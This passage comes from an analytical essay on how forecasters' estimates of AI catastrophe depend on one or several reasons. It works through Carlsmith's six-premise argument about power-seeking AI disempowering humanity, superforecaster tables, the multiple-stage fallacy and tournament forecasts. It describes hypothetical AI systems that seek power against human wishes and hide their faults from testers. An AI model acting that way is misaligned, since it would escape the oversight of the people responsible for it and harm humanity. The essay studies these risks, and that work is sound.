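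Reasons are disjunctive if any one of them would be enough, as with Ana's five safeguards, but that doesn't make them independent. Shah acknowledged that much of his approach depends on the "approximate continuity assumption" in Google DeepMind's safety plan, which holds that AI improves fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power and labour. The company relies on this assumption when it looks between three months and five years ahead instead of trying to solve every problem of superintelligence now. If the assumption failed, it would undermine both Shah's expectation of early warnings and his employer's plan for using them.

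As in 2019, Shah distinguished smooth progress from slow progress. If AI systems took over AI research, progress could become very fast in calendar time while remaining smooth relative to the effort put in. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarises Shah's expectation as a process lasting years rather than months. Shah thought safety research could keep up, because the same AI systems could do that work too, but he was much less sure about governments. Anyone looking for a shared assumption about speed therefore needs to specify which kind of fast progress they mean. A sudden leap would weaken both safeguards that depend on legislation and those that depend on technical research. Smooth progress that is fast in calendar time would weaken the first kind, but the second might survive.

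Shah also pointed out that smooth progress in ability doesn't guarantee smooth changes in motive. A small change in the last stages of training could make a new model behave much worse than its predecessor. An optimist who infers from smooth progress in ability that behaviour won't change suddenly would be making an assumption that Shah doesn't make.

### The case for many weak arguments

It can still make sense to rely on several reasons. In 2013 the mathematician Jonah Sinick argued that many weak arguments are usually a better guide than one relatively strong argument. He used to look for a single strong argument on hard questions, including whether philanthropists should focus on AI risk, and his views kept swinging as new evidence came in. Other people's views held up better, and he came to think this was because they asked which conclusion many weak, largely independent arguments supported.

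His main example was the claim that studying a quantitative subject raises a person's earnings. He gave six arguments for it, including that graduates in such subjects earn more, that finance and software jobs require the skills, and that the degree suggests to employers that a candidate is clever. Each argument has an obvious reply. For instance, the graduates might have earned more anyway, and school mathematics might be enough for the jobs. But if each argument has a 50% chance of being refuted, independently of the others, the chance that all six fail is only about 1.5%.

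Sinick settled on about 90% confidence, rather than the 98.5% that the multiplication gives, because some of the replies overlapped (two of them relied on quantitative courses lowering a student's grades). That leaves more than six times as much doubt. The same kind of correction took Ana from 1.0% to 4.4%.

Readers raised two objections that apply directly to lists of reasons for optimism about AI. One was that people hear arguments selectively. Someone whose friends all belong to one political party will hear dozens of weak arguments for its policies and few against them, and anyone can invent weak arguments for a view they already like. A long list of reasons may therefore reflect who a person talks to.

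Suppose an optimist would find another argument for optimism 90% of the time if AI were going to be safe and 80% of the time if it were not. Finding one should multiply her odds of catastrophe by the likelihood ratio, 80/90, or about 0.89. Five such arguments, even if they were independent, would cut the odds by less than half. Five safeguards that each had a 60% chance of working would cut them about a hundredfold.

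The other objection was that arguments for the same conclusion are often connected in hidden ways. They may rely on the same method, come from the same group of people, follow from a single piece of evidence or need the same background assumption. Sinick accepted that this was a serious weakness and gave an example. An investor likes a start-up because its sector is growing, his colleagues are keen, talented people are joining, and the business looks good to him on its merits. If the sector is in a bubble, that may explain all four reasons, including his own impression of the business.

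He recommended using both approaches together, listing weak arguments on each side, and asking people who disagree to supply theirs. That should help with selection, but less with hidden dependence, because opponents may share the assumption too. A rival who preferred another company in the same sector could argue with the investor at length without either of them mentioning the bubble.

### Counting one source several times

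People often fail to correct for dependence even when they know where it comes from. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked volunteers, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate an unknown number and paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced a noisy but unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three averages, of A with B, A with C and A with D. The second group could therefore work out all four estimates.

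In one round the true number was 10 and the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging those gives 9.88, because computer A gets a weight of 62.5% and each of the others 12.5%. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The two groups differed significantly in nine of the ten rounds, in the direction expected from double-counting.

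Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0, for a full correction, to 1, for treating the averages as independent estimates. The median was 0.05 in the group that saw the separate estimates and 0.68 in the group that saw the averages. Most people in the second group scored near 0 or 1, so they tended either to see the problem and solve it or to miss it altogether. Tripling the payment made them spend longer on the task, but their median fell only to 0.65.

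The error did not come from poor arithmetic or poor instructions. Everyone had to calculate sample averages correctly before taking part, and the error essentially disappeared with only two computers and one average. When the researchers kept two computers but sent more messages based on them, the median score rose from 0.00 to 0.25, even though the necessary calculation was no harder. When volunteers alternated between separate estimates and averages, and were told to watch which kind they were getting, the median was 0.02.

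The task was much more clearly defined than forming a view about AI. The volunteers had a diagram of who reported to whom, but an optimist has no diagram showing which of her reasons depend on slow progress. She would probably find the problem harder, though the experiment can't establish that. The result for extra messages is especially worrying because it suggests that a longer list can make a common source harder to notice. The alternating rounds are more encouraging because they suggest that people can correct for dependence once they are looking for it.

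Readers can make the same error when they count people instead of reasons. Shah noted that all four optimistic researchers AI Impacts spoke to in that series, including himself, thought discontinuous progress was relatively unlikely. Unless each had separate grounds for that view, a reader who treats their optimism as four independent pieces of evidence will count the same assumption four times.

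### When a surprise discredits the model

So far, we have assumed that Ana knows how reliable her safeguards would be if progress were fast. In practice, someone who confidently expected slow progress and was wrong also has to ask what else they were wrong about, because their expectations about developers, governments and the motives of AI systems may all have come from the same picture of how AI works.

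Suppose Ella is 90% confident that her picture of AI is sound. If it is, there is a 10% chance of fast progress, and the risk of catastrophe is 5% if progress is fast and 0.2% if it is slow. If her picture is unsound, she thinks there is a 50% chance of fast progress and puts the risk at 20% either way. Her overall estimate of the risk is 2.6%.

Then progress turns out to be fast. This was five times as likely if her picture was unsound as if it was sound, so her odds that it is sound fall from 9:1 to 9:5, a probability of 64%. Her risk estimate rises to 10.4%. If she had allowed for fast progress but kept 90% confidence in her picture, her estimate would have risen only to 6.5%. The other 3.9 points, half of the total rise, come from her reduced confidence in the picture itself.

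The possibility that her whole picture is wrong also sets a minimum for Ella's original estimate. A 10% chance that it is wrong, with a 20% risk if it is, contributes two percentage points, so she could not consistently have said 1%, however good her reasons looked assuming the picture was right.

Losing trust in a model moves a person's estimate towards whatever they would believe without it. For Ella this was 20%, but someone who would otherwise go by the long record of false alarms about new technology might barely change their estimate, or even lower it.

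Shah described this kind of doubt to AI Impacts in 2019. He said that if fast takeoff were true, many things would be strange and "I don't really understand the world," whereas he could at least picture a plausible world with gradual progress. His 70% therefore seems to include some loss of trust already, and a further increase for it would count the same doubt twice.

A development that shocks other people need not reduce someone's trust in their own model. In the interview recorded in December 2025, 80,000 Hours asked Shah why he had not changed his forecasts for advanced AI when many others had. The biggest recent shock had come from o1 and o3, models that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to reason at length before answering. Shah said that he had expected developers to use reinforcement learning this way since at least 2019, and that events had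 stayed reasonably close to his expectations. He thought that if he had been tracking his forecasts more finely, the two models would probably have moved his dates slightly later, because their skills carried over to other tasks less than they might have.

Shah's account has some support from the time, though hindsight may have shaped it. Safety methods that researchers were already developing in 2019 made little sense unless powerful AI would come from reinforcement learning. He also said he would have changed his mind if models trained on one kind of practical task had become useful at quite different kinds. By the end of 2025, he had seen only a little of that.

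## How can one tell whether an estimate rests on one reason or many?

We can ask a person for the probability of each step on the way to catastrophe and multiply the answers together. Then we change one answer to 100%, keep the others the same and multiply again. Dividing the second result by the first gives the removal factor for that person's doubts about the step. The second result also matters because it is the estimate the person would have without those doubts. A pollster who had done this with Ana and Ben would have seen that news about timing should move Ben much further than Ana.

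The test requires people's numerical estimates for every step of an argument. The best published set of such estimates is for an argument by Joseph Carlsmith, who was then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems will permanently take power from humanity against its wishes. He focused on what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. His argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it.

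| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | His total if the premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: by 2070 it is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
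| High-impact failures: some of them seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically lowers the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.4% |

The six probabilities multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. The last column is calculated from his numbers and does not appear in his report.

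His optimism rests on his reasons for doubting each premise. He saw a 20% chance that there would be no strong incentive to build APS systems, mainly because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the same work. He thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would catch many faults before release. He also expected quite a few smaller accidents to serve as warnings before any trillion-dollar failure. A failure of that size would do about six times as much damage as Hurricane Katrina, but would still be far from defeating humanity.

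Carlsmith's estimate does not rest mainly on any one of these reasons. The largest removal factor is 2.5, for alignment difficulty and for disempowerment, each taken alone, so on these numbers his estimate is structured much like Ana's. If he lost both reasons, his estimate would rise to 32%.

He was unsure of the numbers. Low values for every premise gave a total of about 1%, and high values gave about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also treated 5% as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%.

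### Twenty-one superforecasters

Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, review the argument. Open Philanthropy puts the contract at $231,000. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them labelled AI experts, worked alone and gave a probability for each premise and for the argument as a whole. The table that Good Judgment and Carlsmith published identifies them only by number.

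Here are five of the forecasters. Their premise probabilities come from the public table, and the other figures are calculated from it. No forecaster gave the "if certain" results.

| Forecaster | Product of the six premises | If timelines were certain | Least likely premise | If that premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert 2 | 0.12% | 2.4% | Timelines, 5% | 2.4% |
| Non-expert 4 | 0.38% | 0.63% | Alignment difficulty, 10% | 3.8% |
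| AI Expert 8 | 0.0000018% | 0.000005% | High-impact failures, 0.001% | 0.18% |
| AI Expert 10 | 0.005% | 0.005% | High-impact failures, 0.054% | 9.0% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 19% | Disempowerment, 20% | 80% |

Non-expert 2 gave only a 5% chance of APS systems by 2070. Changing that to 100% raises the risk estimate 20-fold, but only to 2.4%, because this forecaster also gave 50% to incentives, 50% to alignment difficulty, 25% to high-impact failures and 40% to disempowerment. Together with a small doubt about the last premise, those answers cut the risk about 42-fold. The estimate therefore rests on several reasons, of which doubt about timelines is the strongest, though the others combined lower the risk more.

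Non-expert 4's estimate was also well below 1%, at 0.38%, but this forecaster put the probability that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 at 60%. Learning that they certainly will be should therefore raise the estimate by only two-thirds, to 0.63%. Both forecasters would be updating in line with their own numbers, though an observer might think Non-expert 4 stubborn for moving so much less. Non-expert 4's estimate is more sensitive to evidence that AI systems are hard to align, which could multiply it by ten.

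AI Expert 8 has by far the largest removal factor that we can calculate from the table. This forecaster gave 100% to both incentives and alignment difficulty, but only a one in 100,000 chance to high-impact failures. Treating such failures as certain would raise the product 100,000-fold, from one in 57 million to about one in 570, or 0.18%. It would still be that low because AI Expert 8 also gave timelines 35%, disempowerment 1% and catastrophe 50%. This forecaster would therefore remain an optimist even without the premise that high-impact failures are unlikely.

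A huge removal factor is therefore not enough to identify a single defeater. We also have to look at where the estimate ends up once the doubt is removed. AI Expert 10's estimate comes closer to having a single defeater, since making high-impact failures certain raises the product from 0.005% to 9%. (This row averages the forecaster's answers under two definitions of strategic awareness, so it may not match exactly what they believed.) Non-expert 6's estimate most resembles Ben's in structure, but it isn't optimistic. This forecaster was at least 85% sure of every premise except disempowerment, and without that doubt the result would be 80%.

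Testing premises one at a time can also miss an estimate's dependence on a pair of them. AI Expert 1 gave disempowerment a 0.1% chance, and gave the same chance that it would be an existential catastrophe if it happened. The product of all the premises is about one in ten million. Making either of these two certain raises the estimate a thousandfold, but only to 0.01%, so it seems safe against the loss of any one reason. However, making both certain raises it to 10%.

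The table also gives some idea of what kind of news should have moved these forecasters. Fourteen of the 21 put timelines at 60% or higher, so raising that premise to certainty would multiply their products by 1.7 at most. Among the 20 who gave a usable number for every premise, disempowerment was the least likely premise for ten and tied for least likely for two more, while timelines came lowest for one and tied for lowest for another. Most of these people were optimistic because they thought somebody would stop powerful AI if it started doing serious damage, not because they thought it was far away.

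### The group's numbers

After the first round, Good Judgment put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined in. After a last round of updates in May 2023, the final medians were 80% for timelines, 90% for incentives, 58% for alignment difficulty, 25% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe.

These probabilities multiply to 0.21%. Treating the timelines premise as certain would raise the product to 0.26%, a factor of only 1.25. Treating high-impact failures as certain would instead multiply it by four, to 0.84%, and treating disempowerment as certain would multiply it by 20, to 4.2%. Compared with Carlsmith, the group was more worried about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three.

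The last premise differs from the others. Carlsmith, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, calls it substantially a matter of philosophy or ethics. Someone who gives it a low probability may expect that AI systems would build a good future even if they displaced humans. No benchmark result or accident report bears directly on that expectation, so it is hard to imagine news that would remove the premise, even though its removal factor for the group is 2.5.

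A bigger difficulty is that the group's own estimate for the whole argument was 1%, about five times the product of its medians. If we applied the removal factors to the 1% instead, treating disempowerment as certain would raise the group's estimate to 20% rather than 4.2%. We can't tell from the table which is right.

Medians can mislead here, partly because a different person may supply the median for each premise. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises probabilities of 1% and 100%, and another gives them 100% and 1%. Each forecaster's overall estimate is 1%, because of doubt about a single premise. But the median for each premise is 50.5%, and the medians multiply to about 26%. A reader who had only the medians would wrongly conclude that each forecaster had two weak reasons and a moderately high estimate.

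The real table contains the same kind of error. In September 2022 the product of the premise medians was 0.89%, while the median of the forecasters' stated totals was 0.3% and the median of the 20 individual products was about 0.14%. The product of the medians was too high in the first round and lower than the group's stated total in the last one. Group medians may suggest where people disagree with Carlsmith, but we need the individual rows to find out what an estimate rests on.

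Some of the rows also have problems. Fifteen of the 21 forecasters gave a total within a factor of two of the product of their premises, but AI Expert 4's premises multiply to 0.007% and the stated total was 5%, some 700 times higher. AI Expert 9's premises multiply to 0.4%, and the stated total was 15%. In both rows the total is the same as the answer for disempowerment, so these forecasters may have estimated the chance of disempowerment without first supposing that the earlier premises were true. If so, AI Expert 4's 5% for disempowerment may simply be an estimate of the risk, and it is not a reason with a removal factor of 20. Non-expert 10 wrote "20% or around 0%" for the total, where the product is 0.0002%.

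Before interpreting the removal factors, it makes sense to check whether a person's answers multiply to roughly the overall probability they gave. This check is only partial, since some forecasters may have got their totals by multiplying. The answers are also rough: Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, an earlier questionnaire that the superforecasters' survey closely followed, asked reviewers only for a "loose sense" of how likely each claim was. We shouldn't read much into the difference between a removal factor of 100,000 and one of 20,000.

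### Premises that depend on one another

Each answer assumes that the earlier premises hold, so the six premises are not independent reasons. This helps with timelines because, if Non-expert 2's other five answers do assume that APS systems are feasible by 2070, their product of 2.4% is this person's probability of catastrophe if such systems are feasible by then, and it doesn't depend on the premises being independent.

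Later premises need more care. Setting disempowerment to certain means supposing that if AI systems did a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, nobody would manage to stop them before humanity lost control. This is a weaker supposition than that AI systems have actually disempowered humanity. That would mean the first four premises were also true, leaving only the last one uncertain, which the group put at 40%.

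As with Ana's regulator, the right revision depends on how the forecaster comes to believe this. Suppose she starts with the group's median answers. If she learns that no government could shut down data centres in time, she can keep her other answers and move to 4.2%. If she comes to expect far more capable AI systems, she may also expect them to be better at hiding their faults from testers. Raising alignment difficulty from 58% to 75% and high-impact failures from 25% to 50% then gives about 11%.

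### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics object to estimating an event's probability by breaking it into stages. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky attacks a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Trump had passed the first four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

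Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, finds three errors in forecasts of this kind. First, people don't revise their view of the later stages enough when they assume the earlier ones have happened. A Trump who has won four stages is a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August. Second, they overlook other possible ways to reach the outcome. Third, they avoid very high and very low probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages.

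Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, made the same complaint about Carlsmith. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he points out that someone trying to look reasonably uncertain about six steps will end up near 1 in 64, or about 1.5%, whatever the question, and near 12.5% with three steps. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares's own probabilities came to 77% with three premises and 69% with six, and he suspected that he had fallen for the fallacy himself.

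If people drift towards the middle when a survey asks them about many steps, the drift distorts this test as well as the total. Someone who answers 50% to all six questions gives every premise a removal factor of two, and so appears to have many weak reasons even if they privately rely on one.

The number of steps affects the removal factors even when nobody makes a mistake. Carlsmith's appendix restates his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The last premise combines high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe. Its removal factor is five, twice the highest in the six-premise version, although his beliefs had barely changed. Similarly, splitting the group's 5% for disempowerment into five steps at 55% each would turn one reason with a removal factor of 20 into five reasons with factors of 1.8. There is no correct number of steps,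 so the test can compare two people only if they have given probabilities for the same list of steps.

Several people have defended the method of breaking an estimate into steps. Yudkowsky had held up Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work as an especially bad case. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, as he should, and that he knew of no serious alternative route to the outcome. Businesses use the same technique to predict how many people will get through each step on the way to a purchase, and he thought this worked much better than guessing the final figure. He conceded that it is very hard to imagine having been surprised three times and then judge the fourth step as if the surprises had really happened. Experienced forecasters routinely break questions up, and Asterisk's *How Not To Predict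 The Future* says that doing this well can keep biases in check.

Carlsmith answered that some claims do have many parts. If somebody predicts that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery, you should consider each part separately. Otherwise, you could overlook how many things must happen for the prediction to come true. When one underlying factor affects several premises, he recommended making that factor a premise itself. Ana could make slow progress a premise in this way.

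Listing alternatives can cause the opposite error and push a probability too high, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* argues. If someone names six independent routes to disaster and gives each a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 47%. A long list of ways humanity might be saved can likewise inflate an optimist's confidence in survival. Soares made a similar point when Carlsmith reversed his argument to give probabilities for survival instead.

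The superforecasters were willing to give extreme numbers. Nearly a third of their answers in the 20 complete rows are 5% or lower, or 95% or higher. Good Judgment's survey also warned them about the fallacy and asked whether multiplying gave them a different answer from estimating the total directly. So drift towards the middle probably didn't make most of their estimates low.

A more serious worry is that forecasters may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true. This would mostly affect their estimates for the late premises, where much of the optimism was. To estimate the probability of disempowerment properly, a forecaster has to picture a world in which companies have built APS systems and released dangerous ones, power-seeking systems have already caused over a trillion dollars of damage, and precautions have repeatedly failed. Soares thought there was little difference in capability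 between an AI that could do that much damage and one that could kill everyone. Carlsmith was somewhat sympathetic to this view and was considering changing his own estimate for disempowerment.

Suppose the group would have put disempowerment at 20% instead of 5% if it had pictured more vividly a world in which the earlier steps had already gone wrong. The product of its medians would then have been 0.84% from the start, and the removal factor for disempowerment would have been five. A very low probability late in the list may reflect a strong reason for optimism, or the forecaster may still have been thinking about the world as it is now, and we can't tell which from the number. It would help to ask the forecaster to describe what has already gone wrong by that stage, and then ask for the probability again.

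### What a fixed deadline does to timelines

The factor of 1.25 for the group's timelines measures how much its estimate would rise if the group became certain that APS systems will be feasible at some point before 2070. Learning that they will be feasible by 2035 should raise the estimate much more, because it would leave 35 years for the other premises to come true before the deadline.

A forecaster can fix this by treating early and late arrival separately, as Dan had to. Suppose a forecaster divides the group's 80% into a 20% chance that APS systems become feasible before 2040, with a 0.6% risk of catastrophe by 2070 if they do, and a 60% chance that they become feasible between 2040 and 2070, with a 0.15% risk. Learning that the systems will certainly arrive before 2070 would raise the estimate from 0.21% to 0.26%, but learning that they will arrive before 2040 would raise it to 0.6%.

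The choice of deadline can also make timelines look like a stronger or weaker reason than they are. In a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 12% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. If a catastrophe requires AGI, the removal factor for doubts about its arrival is 8.3 with a 2043 deadline, 2.5 with a 2070 deadline and 1.7 with a 2100 deadline, even though the forecasters' views about AI are the same in each case.

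The removal factor for timelines also depends on which milestone we use. The same group gave APS systems an 80% chance of arriving by 2070 and AGI a 40% chance. Both figures can be right because the milestones are defined differently, though Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions differ enough to explain such a gap.

A deadline also lowers an estimate by leaving out whatever happens afterwards. Non-expert 2's 0.12% excludes a catastrophe in 2071, and a forecaster who expects APS systems in 2080 can put timelines at 5% without thinking the systems any less dangerous. When Good Judgment asked about a longer period, the group gave a 6% chance that humanity would go extinct or have its future drastically curtailed by 2200 through loss of control of AGI, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. Dividing the group's earlier 1% by its 80% for timelines gives only 1.25%. The later deadline allows another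 130 years for something to go wrong, but it may not explain all of the gap, because the two questions also define the technology and the outcome differently.

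## What did forecasters say faster AI progress would do to their estimates?

Faster AI progress weakens some reasons for a low risk estimate much more than others. It is direct evidence against the belief that human-level AI is far off, and it leaves less time to prepare. But people who think AI will have no motive to do harm usually expect that to be true whenever human-level AI arrives. Killing everyone would also remain difficult, since a remote island will be about as hard to reach in 2035 as in 2075. So if AI improves faster than expected, optimists who rely on long timelines and preparation should raise their estimates a lot, while those who rely on AI's motives or the difficulty of killing everyone should raise theirs much less.

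Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave some reasons for optimism that depend on when advanced AI arrives and some that don't. Hadshar, who summarised their arguments with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists several of the second kind, including the difficulty of reaching and killing everyone and the possibility that AI will improve security as well as weaken it. Some opposing arguments suggest that speed would affect even these reasons. A system that kept improving itself might find ways of killing that AI lacks today, and if progress were sudden, people might get only a few attempts at giving it safe goals.

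Fast progress can also strengthen a safeguard, because it gives governments more reason to act even though it leaves them less time. The institute's 2023 project with skeptics and more worried participants began just after OpenAI released GPT-4. Six of the eleven worried participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were responding to the danger.

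### Extinction, given human-level AI by 2070

The tournament's 169 forecasters included superforecasters and specialists in AI and other dangers. These were their median estimates of the risk from AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
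| The same: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to reduce the disagreement between the two sides. The two sides were about equally accurate on the 38 near-term questions covered by the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so there is no obvious reason to prefer either side's judgment.

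After the tournament, the institute asked participants how likely human extinction would be if AGI had arisen by 2070. AGI meant cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transform the world to a comparable degree. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100, 4.4 times their tournament median of 0.225%, which did not assume AGI by 2070. The domain experts' median tripled, from 2% to 6%.

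However, the two questions were worded differently. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, and counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. The follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about the probability of "human extinction", with no cause specified. The superforecasters in the tournament put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, the same as their answer given AGI. Someone who took the follow-up question literally could therefore have answered 1% without thinking AGI changed the risk. Most respondents probably had AI in mind, because the question began with AGI, but the wording may account for part of the fourfold rise.

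The institute also asked about "transformative AI", which it defined as AI that makes the world economy more than 15% larger in some year than in any year before. If this happened by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was again 1%. They thought it very unlikely to happen, with a median probability of 3.75% according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

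These numbers let us check whether doubt about transformative AI was a single defeater. If extinction could happen only through transformative AI arriving before 2070, a forecaster who gave such AI a 3.75% chance and extinction a 0.225% chance would have to put the risk of extinction given such AI at 6% (0.225% divided by 3.75%). The median answer was only 1%. Transformative AI by 2070 therefore contributes 3.75% of 1%, or about 0.04 percentage points, which is a sixth of the estimate. The rest must come from futures in which transformative AI arrives after 2070 or AI is deadly without having produced such growth.

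A smaller change in beliefs about timing should have a smaller effect. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. The model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when it uses the superforecasters' own forecasts of computing prices and spending. That is nine times the chance they gave when asked directly. Someone who held all the median views and then accepted the 35% figure should raise her estimate of extinction from 0.225% to about 0.48%.

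The 2100 deadline also keeps these estimates low. Given AGI by 2070, the superforecasters put extinction by 2200 at 3%, with two-thirds of that risk coming after 2100. The experts put it at 7% by 2200, only one point higher than their figure for 2100. News that AGI will arrive early should therefore raise an estimate more than these answers suggest, as with Carlsmith's 2070 deadline.

### Slow and rapid progress to 2030

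The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a similar question between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its members gave the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years, first supposing that progress up to 2030 was slow and then that it was rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts:

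| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' estimates of the risk by 2050 and by 2100 are five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow, and their estimate for 2030 is more than 12 times higher. These ratios are larger than the removal factor for the belief that progress won't be rapid, because the experts didn't expect the slow scenario. When the panel began, *Introducing LEAP* reported a 28% chance that "slow" would describe events better than "moderate" or "rapid". The panel's overall estimates were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, so learning that progress will be rapid would multiply the estimated risk by 3.3 for 2030 and by 2.5 for 2050.

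Rapid progress by 2030 would surprise most of the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming that it comes this century. Supposing that AI matches the best humans at everything by 2030, the median expert still put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at only 10%, with half of that risk falling after 2050. Human-level AI is no longer far off in this scenario, so other reasons must be keeping the estimate low.

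In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises risk because it gives policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely a disaster was to reach the 10% threshold. Some of them therefore had a further reason for optimism, which faster progress would do little to weaken.

A small pilot study in 2025 separated forecasters' beliefs about the speed of AI progress from their beliefs about its consequences. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in pace before 2029, so that two years brought as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. On the assumption that AI systems could outdo human researchers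 on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so evidence of that ability would remove most of the two groups' disagreement about speed.

Faster AI progress would not remove the forecasters' disagreement about what happens next. METR also asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in one year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, while the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their probabilities by similar factors when they supposed that progress had tripled in pace, but the gap between them remained. For example, if two people with estimates of 0.4% and 20% agree that faster progress should triple the odds, their estimates become 1.2% and 43%, which are about 40 points apart.

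Most of the experts took a tripled pace of AI progress to imply AGI, but only some of the superforecasters did. A person who imagines faster progress without human-level AI hasn't given up the belief that human-level AI is far off, so her conditional forecast can't show how much her risk estimate depends on that belief.

### Skeptics who expected powerful AI

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives more detail about what would change an optimist's estimate. The 2023 project brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were more concerned about AI. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%.

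The skeptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. If someone with the skeptics' median views became certain of this milestone but learned nothing more about its date, her risk estimate should rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

Many skeptics expected a long delay between that milestone and any danger. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would have as much power over humans as humans have over other species, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Some skeptics thought a "long tail" of important tasks would still require people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Others expected physical abilities to lag behind cognitive ones, or thought people might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. One skeptic, whom the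 researchers call James, said the risk would look substantially different in the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. James thought it would take time to build a superintelligent system, more time for its goals to go wrong, and a long time for it to try to kill everyone.

The skeptics still gave low estimates partly because they thought catastrophe was far off, but some of that time was the gap they expected between powerful AI and catastrophe. News that cognitive AI will arrive early would weaken this reason only if it also gave them reason to expect robotics, deployment and the other steps to follow quickly.

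The difficulty of killing everyone seems to have been another large reason for the skeptics' low estimates. Their median estimate for the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years was 1%, about eight times their median for existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median was 32%, only 1.6 times its 20% for existential catastrophe. The comparison isn't exact, because society's recovery after a disaster is another difference between the two outcomes. Still, it suggests that the skeptics were much more confident than the concerned group that some people would survive, and faster progress would not obviously reduce that confidence.

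### What would the skeptics have learned from?

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to find events whose occurrence or absence before 2030 would most change people's estimates. They ranked events by "value of information", which measures how much a person expects to learn from finding out whether the event happens. An event ranks highly if it would change the estimate a lot and has a reasonable chance of happening.

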